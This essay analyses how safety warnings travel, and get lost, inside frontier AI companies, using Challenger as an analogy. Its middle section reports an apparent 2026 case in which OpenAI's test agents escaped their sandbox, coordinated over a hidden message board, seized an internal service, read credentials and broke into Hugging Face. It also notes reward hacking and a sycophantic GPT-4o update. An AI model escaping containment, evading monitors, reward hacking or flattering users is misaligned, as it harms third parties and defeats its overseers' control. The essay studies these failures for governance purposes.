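# How Information and Incentives Shape Safety Decisions in Organisations Building AI

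## How safety information and decisions move through an AI company

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A new model goes through roughly the same stages at each company: engineers train it on large amounts of text and other data, specialists test what it can do, and managers decide whether to release it, to whom and with what restrictions. A choice to train, test, release, pause or restrict a system is a safety-relevant decision if it changes the risk of serious harm, for instance by enabling more people to carry out a large cyberattack or obtain a biological weapon.

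The people who make safety decisions at an AI company seldom run the tests themselves. They rely on what staff tell them, and everyone from the researcher to the chief executive has something at stake in the results, such as a launch date, a bonus, their reputation with colleagues or the company's lead over a rival. Neither problem is unique to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and concludes that people knew of the hazards beforehand but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting.

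The large developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks also describe, in varying detail, the company's decision rights, meaning who may start, stop or approve which activities.

### From a test result to the board

In an invented case, a researcher is testing whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The model scores a little below the threshold at which the company has promised extra safeguards. She reads the transcripts and finds that a faulty software tool cut off many of the answers. With nine days left before the launch, she repairs the tool and reruns twenty of the tasks, and on those the model scores above the threshold.

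OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the levels above a tester. She can run more tests, write down what she found and tell her team lead. The lead decides whether she gets the days for a full rerun, and will usually have a large say in how the Capabilities Report describes the issue. That report gathers the test results and any observations that affect how to interpret them. Neither the tester nor the lead has a formal say over the launch.

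The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that it needs deeper testing. If the model has crossed it, the group also judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The group only makes recommendations to leadership. OpenAI asks it to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and notes that it cannot "filibuster", because leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms.

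The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to launch and accepts the remaining risk. The board of directors oversees the chief executive and can reverse these decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved its safety concerns. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, refers to the same arrangement. These powers depend on the directors knowing that there is something to review, and OpenAI's framework doesn't list findings that must reach them before a launch. The twenty reruns reach the board if someone below includes them or a director asks.

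Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months, setting out the company's case that the danger from its models is acceptably low. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve the report and decide on any development or release plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, later receive the report and the internal criticism, so a researcher's objection may reach directors in close to its original wording. The board and the trust need to approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers are creating anyway.

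Google gives outsiders less information. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an "appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. The governance chapter is a single paragraph that names no body, so an outsider reading only the framework could not tell who would hear about the twenty reruns. Elsewhere, Google (2026) says that staff approve model releases in a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and mentions a council on artificial general intelligence that brings together senior managers and members of the parent company's board.

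### Where a warning can disappear

The finding loses detail at each of these levels. The researcher has transcripts, a broken tool and twenty results. The Capabilities Report may have one sentence saying that a subset of tasks scored higher after a software fix. The recommendation to the chief executive may have only the verdict, "below threshold", which is true of the full test but leaves out the reason to doubt it. This happens without anyone lying, because each author cuts what seems minor for a reader with less time.

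Specialisation can also hide risks. The biologist who wrote a model's test tasks, the engineer who maintains the testing software and the product manager who plans to connect the model to new tools each see only part of the risk, and the danger may arise only when the parts combine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), describes an extreme case in which each employee's act is legitimate but the acts together break the law, and some of the employees don't know it.

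Companies also deliberately withhold some facts from most of their staff. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. Its stated reason is that some facts material to the risk are too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. This concern is serious because a leaked weakness can cause harm. But Anthropic also counts on employees to object when the public version of a report leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the unredacted one. At OpenAI, employees may ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive material.

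The researcher may also be reluctant to report the score. She knows that twenty tasks are a small sample, that a full rerun will disrupt her colleagues' schedule, and that she will look foolish if the score drops back. Pay and measured targets can add to her reluctance. Kroll and colleagues list "no bad news" cultures and relentless rush work among the preconditions for disaster that they see across the technology industry.

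Both OpenAI and Anthropic let staff raise concerns outside the usual reporting chain. Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and can choose a recipient who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, substantiated or not. OpenAI's channel is a little broader because staff can also raise concerns about how the company implements its framework. A separate OpenAI process handles safety incidents identified by monitoring software, employees, users or the press. However, a doubt about whether a test undercounted is not obviously a breach or an incident, so a researcher might never think to use either route.

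Four parties have to pass the warning on before it reaches the board: the researcher, her lead, the advisory group and the executives. If each does so with probability 0.7, a number invented for illustration, and independently of the others, the warning reaches the board with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. About three in four warnings would be lost, even though nobody in the chain is especially timid or careless.

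A direct line to a director that works half the time, independently of the chain, would raise the probability that a warning arrives from 0.24 to 0.62. The warning would fail to arrive only if both routes failed, so the probability is 1 − (1 − 0.24) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.62. To match this without the direct line, each of the four people in the chain would have to pass on about 89% of warnings instead of 70%.

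The 62% figure assumes that the chain and the direct line fail independently. Suppose instead that half of all weeks are deadline weeks. In quiet weeks, each level passes on a warning with probability 0.81 and the direct line works 80% of the time; in deadline weeks, these figures drop to 0.47 and 20%. Averaged over the year, the chain still delivers 24% of warnings and the direct line still works half the time, but together they deliver 56% of warnings rather than 62%, because both are weaker in the same weeks. The combined rate is 89% in quiet weeks but only 24% in deadline weeks, when the company is deciding whether to launch.

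The arithmetic is crude because real warnings are more often weakened than lost, and because a direct line to the director also carries false alarms, which a busy director may learn to ignore.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The best-known explanation of why competent people would drop a warning comes from Vaughan's work on Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, held an emergency teleconference with NASA. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints between booster segments against hot gas would fail in the cold. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they advised against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. Challenger lifted off the next morning at 36°F and broke apart after 73 seconds,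 killing all seven people aboard.

Vaughan first took this for ordinary misconduct. She told the magazine that, from the official commission's report, it looked as if there had been "amoral, calculating managers". But in the National Archives she found that NASA had a clear procedure for making such decisions and had consistently followed it. Engineers had seen damage to the O-rings on earlier flights, but they could examine the rings only after a shuttle came back. Each time they worked out the cause and fixed it, at one stage with heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning. Over the years NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to see a departure from safe practice as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

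*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) draws four mechanisms from Vaughan and later writers and argues that all four now operate inside frontier developers.

Production pressure is the push to meet deadlines and output targets, which makes safety checks look like delay. The shuttle's launch had already slipped several times. NASA had once required proof that a flight was safe, but now the engineers had to prove that this one was unsafe, and they did not have the data. Barkett and colleagues argue that competition among AI companies has shifted the burden of proof in the same way. The works they cite for this include a 2014 book and a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race, both older than any of the releases in question, so the claim is closer to a hypothesis than a finding. Under their written rules, OpenAI and Google require those who want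 to launch a model above a capability threshold to show that its safeguards are sufficient. Below the threshold, the burden falls on anyone who doubts that the model is safe. Google treats a model that has reached no threshold as an acceptable risk, and a researcher with twenty reruns would have to overcome that presumption.

Barkett and colleagues use "false assurance from past success" to mean treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. They call this inference logically invalid, which is slightly too strong, because past success is weak evidence about similar conditions. The space shuttle had flown 24 missions safely before Challenger's last flight. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 12% per flight, and it was even weaker evidence about a launch 17 degrees colder than the engineers' limit. A more capable AI model is also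 a new condition. In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI accepts that new kinds of risk may require strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Google, by contrast, includes the "historical incidence" of related events among its reasons for finding a risk acceptable.

Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep information from those who need it, without anyone hiding it. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, finds it in poor communication between the layers of the agency's administration. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book, adds that knowledge was scattered in silos and that people explained away unwelcome test results. For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues point to safety teams, product teams and leaders who work with different information,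 and to the safety researchers who have resigned in public. The resignations fit this mechanism poorly. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, described himself as an executive of the company and its head of alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, so his concerns almost certainly reached the company's other leaders. His departure shows that he and they disagreed, which is a different problem from information failing to reach them.

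The last of the four is the erosion of independent oversight. At NASA, safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed, and Barkett and colleagues add that the expertise needed to check them builds up mainly inside the companies. "Erosion" describes aviation better than AI, because Boeing's own staff came to exercise the regulator's authority before the 737 MAX crashes, while AI has never had an equivalent regulator. Still, this is the best supported part of the diagnosis, because the dependence on self-assessment is easy to confirm from the frameworks themselves. The paper's remedies follow from that dependence, and the main one is to have safety staff report to someone other than the managers who want to release the product.

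### The amoral calculator

Vaughan had expected to find "amoral calculators" at NASA, a term she takes from Kagan and Scholz (1984). It describes managers under competitive pressure who break a rule whenever G > pL, where G is the gain, L the penalty and p the chance of having to pay it. This is still the common explanation of corporate misconduct, and many critics of AI companies assume something like it. Much of what AI companies do breaks no law, so for them the claim becomes that leaders see a danger, weigh it and go ahead because the company stands to gain more than it risks. L has a ceiling however large the harm to other people, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

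Vaughan grants that some cases fit. A classic study of price fixing in heavy electrical equipment quoted executives who said they had known it was illegal and harmful. Ford's files on the Pinto, a small car, contained a written calculation comparing the cost of a redesign with a figure for the lives lost without one. Wider searches have found less evidence of such calculation. A review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only 2. Interviews with managers mostly suggest that they do not think in terms of likely punishment, although surveys using hypothetical scenarios found some deterrent effect in some situations. The review's finding may not apply to AI companies, which are not public bodies. The lack of a written calculation is also weak evidence that nobody made one, since managers who expect lawyers to read their files have a reason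 not to write it down.

The two accounts lead to different expectations about what an investigator would find after a bad decision.

| | If leaders had normalised the danger | If leaders had calculated |
|---|---|---|
| What the deciders knew | The warning never reached them, or reached them as a familiar, tolerated matter | The warning reached them and they understood it |
| The records | People write as if they believe the system is safe | Documents, where they exist, set the cost of delay against the harm |
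| The procedure | Staff followed it | Someone skipped, bent or concealed a step |
| The history | A run of smaller exceptions without visible harm | Perhaps nothing; one large gain is enough |
| What would have changed the choice | A better channel for the warning, or reviewers outside the chain | A larger or likelier penalty |

Real cases may not fit neatly into one column. A chief executive may weigh costs and benefits carefully, but use a summary that no longer includes the warning. Leaders may also know the risk, weigh it and go ahead in good faith because they think a less careful rival would otherwise set the pace. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain in each risk report whether the benefits justify the risks, so weighing them is not in itself a sign of bad faith. It matters more whether the leaders weighed them openly and whose gain decided the outcome.

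Barkett and colleagues propose a test that outsiders could run on published documents. If a company is learning, changes to its safety policy should follow new information about safety. If it is normalising deviance, they should follow competitors' moves and grow more permissive. However, a calculating company would also loosen its rules after a rival's launch, so the test can distinguish learning from the other two but not those two from each other. Individual revisions can also be hard to interpret. In October 2024, Anthropic changed one of the triggers for a comprehensive assessment of its models from three months of accumulated improvements to six, saying the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing over better methods. That may be true, but a company drifting towards laxer testing would sincerely believe the same thing.

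### How far the analogy holds

Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the 737 MAX because investigators left unusually full records of them. They concede that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail that found normalization in all of these industries. But if normalization is that common, and most organisations that undergo it never have a catastrophe, then finding it at an AI company would not show how close that company is to one.

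AI companies also talk about their own dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did. They employ safety teams, and some publish a good deal on how things might go wrong. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help while the structure stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify. NASA's later history gives them some support. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book came out, insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing at launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return. Foam had hit shuttles before, and NASA had come to regard it as normal.

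An engineer can take out an O-ring and measure the damage, but with an AI model it is often unclear whether a strange result is a warning or just how the system behaves. Deviance also has to be judged against a standard, and AI has few standards older than the companies' own policies. Kroll and colleagues are more confident that the older lessons apply to AI. They think it is a mistake to treat AI as so new that safety engineering must start from nothing, because accidents arise from whole systems of people, incentives and machines, whatever the components. But they are discussing AI systems already in use, such as a model that allocates hospital care, and they reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future AI. Preventing such disasters is a large part of why the companies wrote their frameworks.

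## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026: what OpenAI staff saw and who was told

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in, and the company took a week to find out that they had done so. But its staff had seen agents breaking the rules of their environment more than six weeks before the intrusion, and twice more in the two weeks before it.

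Most of what outsiders know about this comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Only a few of its 37 pages concern what employees noticed and decided. A month later, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed executives months before the intrusion to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests.

According to OpenAI, the people in charge lacked information, but according to the Times, executives had a warning and put the release schedule first. Staff may also have had the facts and misread them, or understood them when nobody was responsible for acting. The remedy depends on which of these happened, because better reporting lines help only when information is missing.

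| Date (2026) | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | OpenAI records no action |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | An internal service went down, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They closed the holes they knew of and rebuilt the service |
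| 7 July | No new sign recorded | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while the agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

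### The sighting in late May

That spring OpenAI was training several new research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. OpenAI had cut off many of the agents in these runs from the internet and from one another. By 26 May some had got online anyway and were leaving each other messages on an internal service meant for downloading software. OpenAI writes that around the same time an internal team observed "instances of disallowed internet access" and an agent using the message board. It doesn't identify the team or say whether its members worked on research or security, or whom they told.

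The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. Some employees knew, but whether the company could have acted on that knowledge depends on whether they told someone with the authority to stop a training run.

The team may have carried on because what it saw looked familiar. Models in training often cheat, which is known as reward hacking. OpenAI calls this a long-standing problem and says that the vast majority of the cheating consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. An agent that went online to look for a missing file would have resembled the most common kind of cheat. But this agent was not supposed to have internet access at all, so a barrier had failed. A researcher whose job is to prevent cheating on training tasks might fix the task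 and give little thought to the barrier. This is conjecture, since OpenAI gives no reasons. It would fit Vaughan's normalization of deviance, although NASA took years to get used to damaged O-rings and this would have taken weeks at most.

It is also unclear whose problem it was. The agent was cheating at its task, which is a matter for the people who train it, and getting past a network barrier, which is a matter for security. OpenAI says in its plan of action that such behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. The company offers this as a lesson for the future, but it also applies to anyone who saw the agents in May and wondered where to report them.

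Nothing published suggests that anyone weighed the May sighting against a deadline, which could have happened only if someone with a deadline had heard about it.

### The alert of 27 June

A month later, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also worked out that the agents were using the internal service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the test "was not required".

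On 27 June the tool worked, and staff investigated and found out what was happening, but they misjudged what it meant or what they were entitled to do about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. For that day, only "failed to act on" is accurate.

ExploitGym explained only part of what the responders had found, but it is easy to imagine how they could have mistaken it for the whole explanation. The alert was about hacking, and it came from a hacking test that OpenAI runs with some safeguards switched off so that the results reflect everything the model can do. Each agent's task was to break into a target that OpenAI had set up for it. The task didn't include conferring with other agents or exploring the company's network.

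The word "advised" is also unclear, because OpenAI doesn't say who received the advice or who could have overruled it. In August the company promised to clarify who may pause or terminate an activity when a model misbehaves, as part of new escalation rules. This suggests that the answer may not have been clear in June. The Preparedness Framework would not have helped the on-call staff much, because it assigns the chief executive the decision to launch a model, not the decision to halt a test on a weekend.

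27 June 2026 was a Saturday, and the alerts of 5 and 19 July both came on Sundays. That may be a coincidence, and OpenAI doesn't say how it staffs its weekends. But agents run around the clock, and the managers and researchers who might have recognised the significance of agents talking to each other mostly don't work around the clock. A decision left to whoever is on call will often fall to someone who knows the network better than the models.

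OpenAI also doesn't say whether these responders had heard about the May sighting. If they hadn't, they would have seen what looked like a single odd test, rather than behaviour that had lasted a month and spread from training into testing.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they had been using. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had identified. On 6 July OpenAI reported one flaw to the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had regained internet access by another route.

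The security team's response was quick and orderly for a software fault, but closing one hole was only a partial fix because the models had learned to look for holes and tell each other about them. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the agents' message board, and on 8 July agents set up a new one. OpenAI notes that these agents came from a model that had trained during the weeks when the old board and the illicit internet access were available.

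OpenAI explains the restart in a single sentence, writing that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time.

That sentence makes two claims, which describe different failures. The leaders lacked information if they didn't know that the message board existed, but misjudged it if they knew of it and didn't see why it mattered. The second claim would be redundant if none of them had heard of the board, so the wording suggests that some may have heard about the messages and thought little of them.

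"Not apparent" also leaves out the cause. It would be true if the finding of 27 June sat in a ticket that nobody opened, if someone mentioned it in a meeting about restoring the service, or if a leader read it and didn't pursue it. The sentence covers only the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, not the heads of the research teams whose models were in training or the executives above them.

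The timing makes the statement more damaging. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, eight days before the incident of 5 July, and they presumably worked for the leaders to whom it was not apparent. The warning had to go up only one or two levels within a single function, rather than from a researcher to the boardroom, but it seems not to have reached those leaders.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published alongside the report, adds that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood", but doesn't say by whom. The team that saw the agents in May may have understood them but not been involved in the decision of 7 July.

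Security specialists have harshly criticised the restart. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams argues that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting the service and still added no monitoring to catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". The report supports him on the facts, since the measures it lists for 5 and 6 July include removed credentials, blocked paths and tighter limits on requests, but no extra monitoring. Whether that amounts to negligence depends on what a competent team would have done. But watching a system closely after an intruder has controlled it is an ordinary precaution, and it would have made sense even to leaders who didn't know about the message board.

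The tests resumed only two days after the service was taken offline. Schedule pressure could explain that speed, but so could the engineers' belief that they had found and fixed the fault. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or what they considered. Its blog post promises clearer rules about who can "approve restarting" a run, which suggests that responsibility for the decision was unclear inside the company as well.

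### From Hugging Face's announcement to OpenAI's

Between 8 and 19 July, staff did lack information. OpenAI mentions no employee who saw the agents return to the internet or enter Hugging Face's systems. The service's logs held traces, such as three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. But these come from OpenAI's later reconstruction, and staff could learn from the logs only by reading them.

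Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and, as Fortune (2026) reported, attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. The next day OpenAI got in touch "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to find out whether its own data was affected. By then, various OpenAI employees had between them seen agents get online without permission, cooperate, and take over an internal service. Someone who knew all of this might have been alarmed by the announcement, but the person who wrote to Hugging Face may have known none of it. This is the closest the story comes to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, because the information could stay divided among employees without anyone hiding it.

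The accounts differ slightly on how OpenAI found out. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, told the Black Hat security conference in August that staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to the technical report, however, an internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to the agents, though they did not yet have any sign of a link with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind and contacted the company, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. On either account, OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026).

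On both 27 June and 19 July, a cybersecurity monitoring tool led responders to ExploitGym. In June they let the test run on. In July they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and in those hours the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including some credentials for the monitoring tool. The visible difference is that by 19 July the agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The incident of 5 July had similarly begun with a service that no longer worked. Staff acted when the agents damaged or threatened something the company depended on, but let the work continue in May and June, when the agents had only escaped their limits.

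### The employees' emails

The Times article, also published by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), describes an earlier warning. Two employees emailed top executives that they were worried OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures as a result.

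The reporters saw messages that set out the employees' concerns, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the word of the employees, who were not authorised to speak publicly. The article gives no date beyond "months before" the models went rogue and doesn't name the executives. Nobody has published the emails.

If the account is right, the executives received the warning, seem to have understood it, and replied with a reason for going ahead, so the headline's word "ignored" is not quite accurate. They decided to let the schedule outweigh the concern, and a better channel for warnings would not have changed that decision.

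The emails and the technical report can both be true, because they concern different facts. The employees warned of a general weakness, probably before the June alert and perhaps before the May sighting. The leaders in OpenAI's report lacked a specific fact in July, and they may not be the executives who received the warnings. But a company that chooses to test without adequate monitoring also limits what it can find out later. If executives turned down better monitoring in the spring, that choice is why some facts were "not apparent" in July.

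OpenAI's own findings suggest that the employees had identified a real gap. Before the incident, the company already used software to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding work. "These monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident," OpenAI writes. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

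That estimate probably slightly overstates how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI later used what it learned from the investigation to improve their ability to spot this kind of behaviour. The employees may also have had a different type of monitoring in mind. But the basic technology existed and the company was using it elsewhere, so the gap in monitoring was due more to the company's priorities than to a lack of technology. By November, OpenAI said it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

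The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, which counts against the idea that a launch date caused the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market, played a smaller part. The schedule could still have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before launch, and a delay to the tests can hold up a release. The on-call staff in June may also have known that executives wanted the tests to move fast, though no published evidence shows that they knew this.

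*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) relays, in Chinese, a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said that the company is committed to safety, takes every report and concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety work faster. In these remarks, he did not dispute that the employees sent the emails or that executives answered as described. The channels are also irrelevant here, since these two employees reached the top of the company without trouble.

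According to employees cited in the same article, the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. So there were people responsible for security in general, but nobody has shown that anyone was responsible for deciding when an agent's behaviour should stop a test.

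Some former staff see a longer pattern. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that employees had raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Their concern was that outsiders could steal the company's secrets, not that models could escape from tests, so it doesn't directly corroborate the emails. But it does show that security warnings could reach the board and still, in the view of those who gave them, change little. OpenAI replied that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. One source said that in August, the month after the intrusion, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production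 engineers to security work.

### What OpenAI left out

In July, Fortune reported, OpenAI promised a technical report of its "learnings for everyone". The published report gives a detailed account of the agents but little information about the people involved. It closes with a table of key events from April to July, many of them timed to the minute, but the table omits the May sighting, the June alert and the decision to resume testing. The accompanying blog post mentions the May sighting but not the June alert, so someone who read only the post would not learn that on-call staff had looked into the agents' behaviour and let the test continue.

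OpenAI does not give any employee's reasons for these choices. IANS complains that the report "raises more questions than it answers", including why the company still lacked sufficient monitoring after learning that agents had got online. Forlini notes that OpenAI also has not published the instructions its researchers gave the agents, which were also a human decision.

OpenAI's partial answer is that the report focuses on technical lessons and that the company is separately reviewing how it responds to misbehaving models. There is also a decent reason not to name the staff who were on call, because doing so would expose them to a lot of abuse for one weekend's judgement and teach their colleagues to write less down. But without naming anyone, OpenAI could still describe what the responders believed, what they thought they had the power to do and whom they told.

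OpenAI also had reasons to be careful that were unrelated to its staff. Fifteen US states had told it to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena in the week of publication. Outside lawyers had hired some of the experts who worked on the response. A company in that position gains little from a frank account of why its employees let a test continue. The legal demands may eventually reveal the records that the report omits.

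For now, few other sources can fill the gap. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins with the restart and ends before anyone at OpenAI recognised the attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, say that two of them had worked on the investigation.

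OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee have reviewed the investigation and the repairs, but it doesn't say when either body first heard that agents were getting online. The committee had no reason to use its powers until its members heard about the agents.

OpenAI's report describes the events but not the reasoning behind them, so readers could easily assume misconduct. Vaughan first made that assumption about Challenger, and gave it up only after reading NASA's own records. Readers could also make the opposite mistake of assuming that everybody meant well and simply didn't know.

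### The problem of hindsight

The alert of 27 June seems a clearer warning now than it was at the time, because readers know what happened two weeks later. OpenAI's investigators went through millions of records of model behaviour with tools they had refined for the purpose. The team in May saw one agent on a message board and some internet access that should not have happened. Nobody had yet seen a group of AI agents attack another company.

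OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day says that they "should have". The blog post's wording is the stronger admission, because it concedes that staff or their managers fell short, not just that an earlier response was possible. Neither document says that an earlier response would have prevented the intrusion, although The Next Web's headline attributes that claim to the company.

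A reasonable person could have seen that the test environment was failing at its main purpose without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, responders already knew that agents were communicating when they were meant to work separately, and moving through a network they were meant to stay out of. On 5 July, they knew that agents had taken control of an internal service.

A rough calculation shows that stopping the test might have been justified even if alerts like that of 27 June rarely preceded a serious breakout. Suppose that only one such alert in fifty does, a figure invented for illustration, and that each stop loses one day of one test. Stopping every time would then lose fifty days of testing for each breakout caught early. After the intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security work and kept its largest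 planned training run on hold. Losing fifty days of a single test would have been minor by comparison, provided that someone used each stop to find out what the agents were doing. The pause of early July didn't help much, because staff spent it repairing the service.

The staff also had options between stopping the test and letting it run. They could have phoned a senior manager, asked an alignment researcher to read some of the agents' messages, or put extra monitoring on the service. Any of these would have been worth doing even if the probability had been much lower than one in fifty.

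The best defence of the on-call staff would be how many alerts they handled that month and how many of those they traced to a hacking test and rightly closed, but OpenAI's report does not include these figures. One more alert could easily have slipped past among hundreds, but the decision to carry on is much harder to understand if there were only three or four.

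## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: usage figures against testers' doubts

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people excessively. The people who approved the launch knew that some testers had doubts, but they gave more weight to figures showing that users liked the new version. OpenAI has explained this decision much more openly than the later restart of its cybersecurity tests.

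OpenAI published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the launch. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The two accounts mostly agree but differ on how clear the testers' warning was.

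### What OpenAI knew before the launch

An update like this one includes a further round of reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, made changes to the chatbot's memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

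Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get a new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off.

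| Evidence | What it covered | Result for HH | Could it have revealed flattery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | Not reliably, since no launch test tracked sycophancy |
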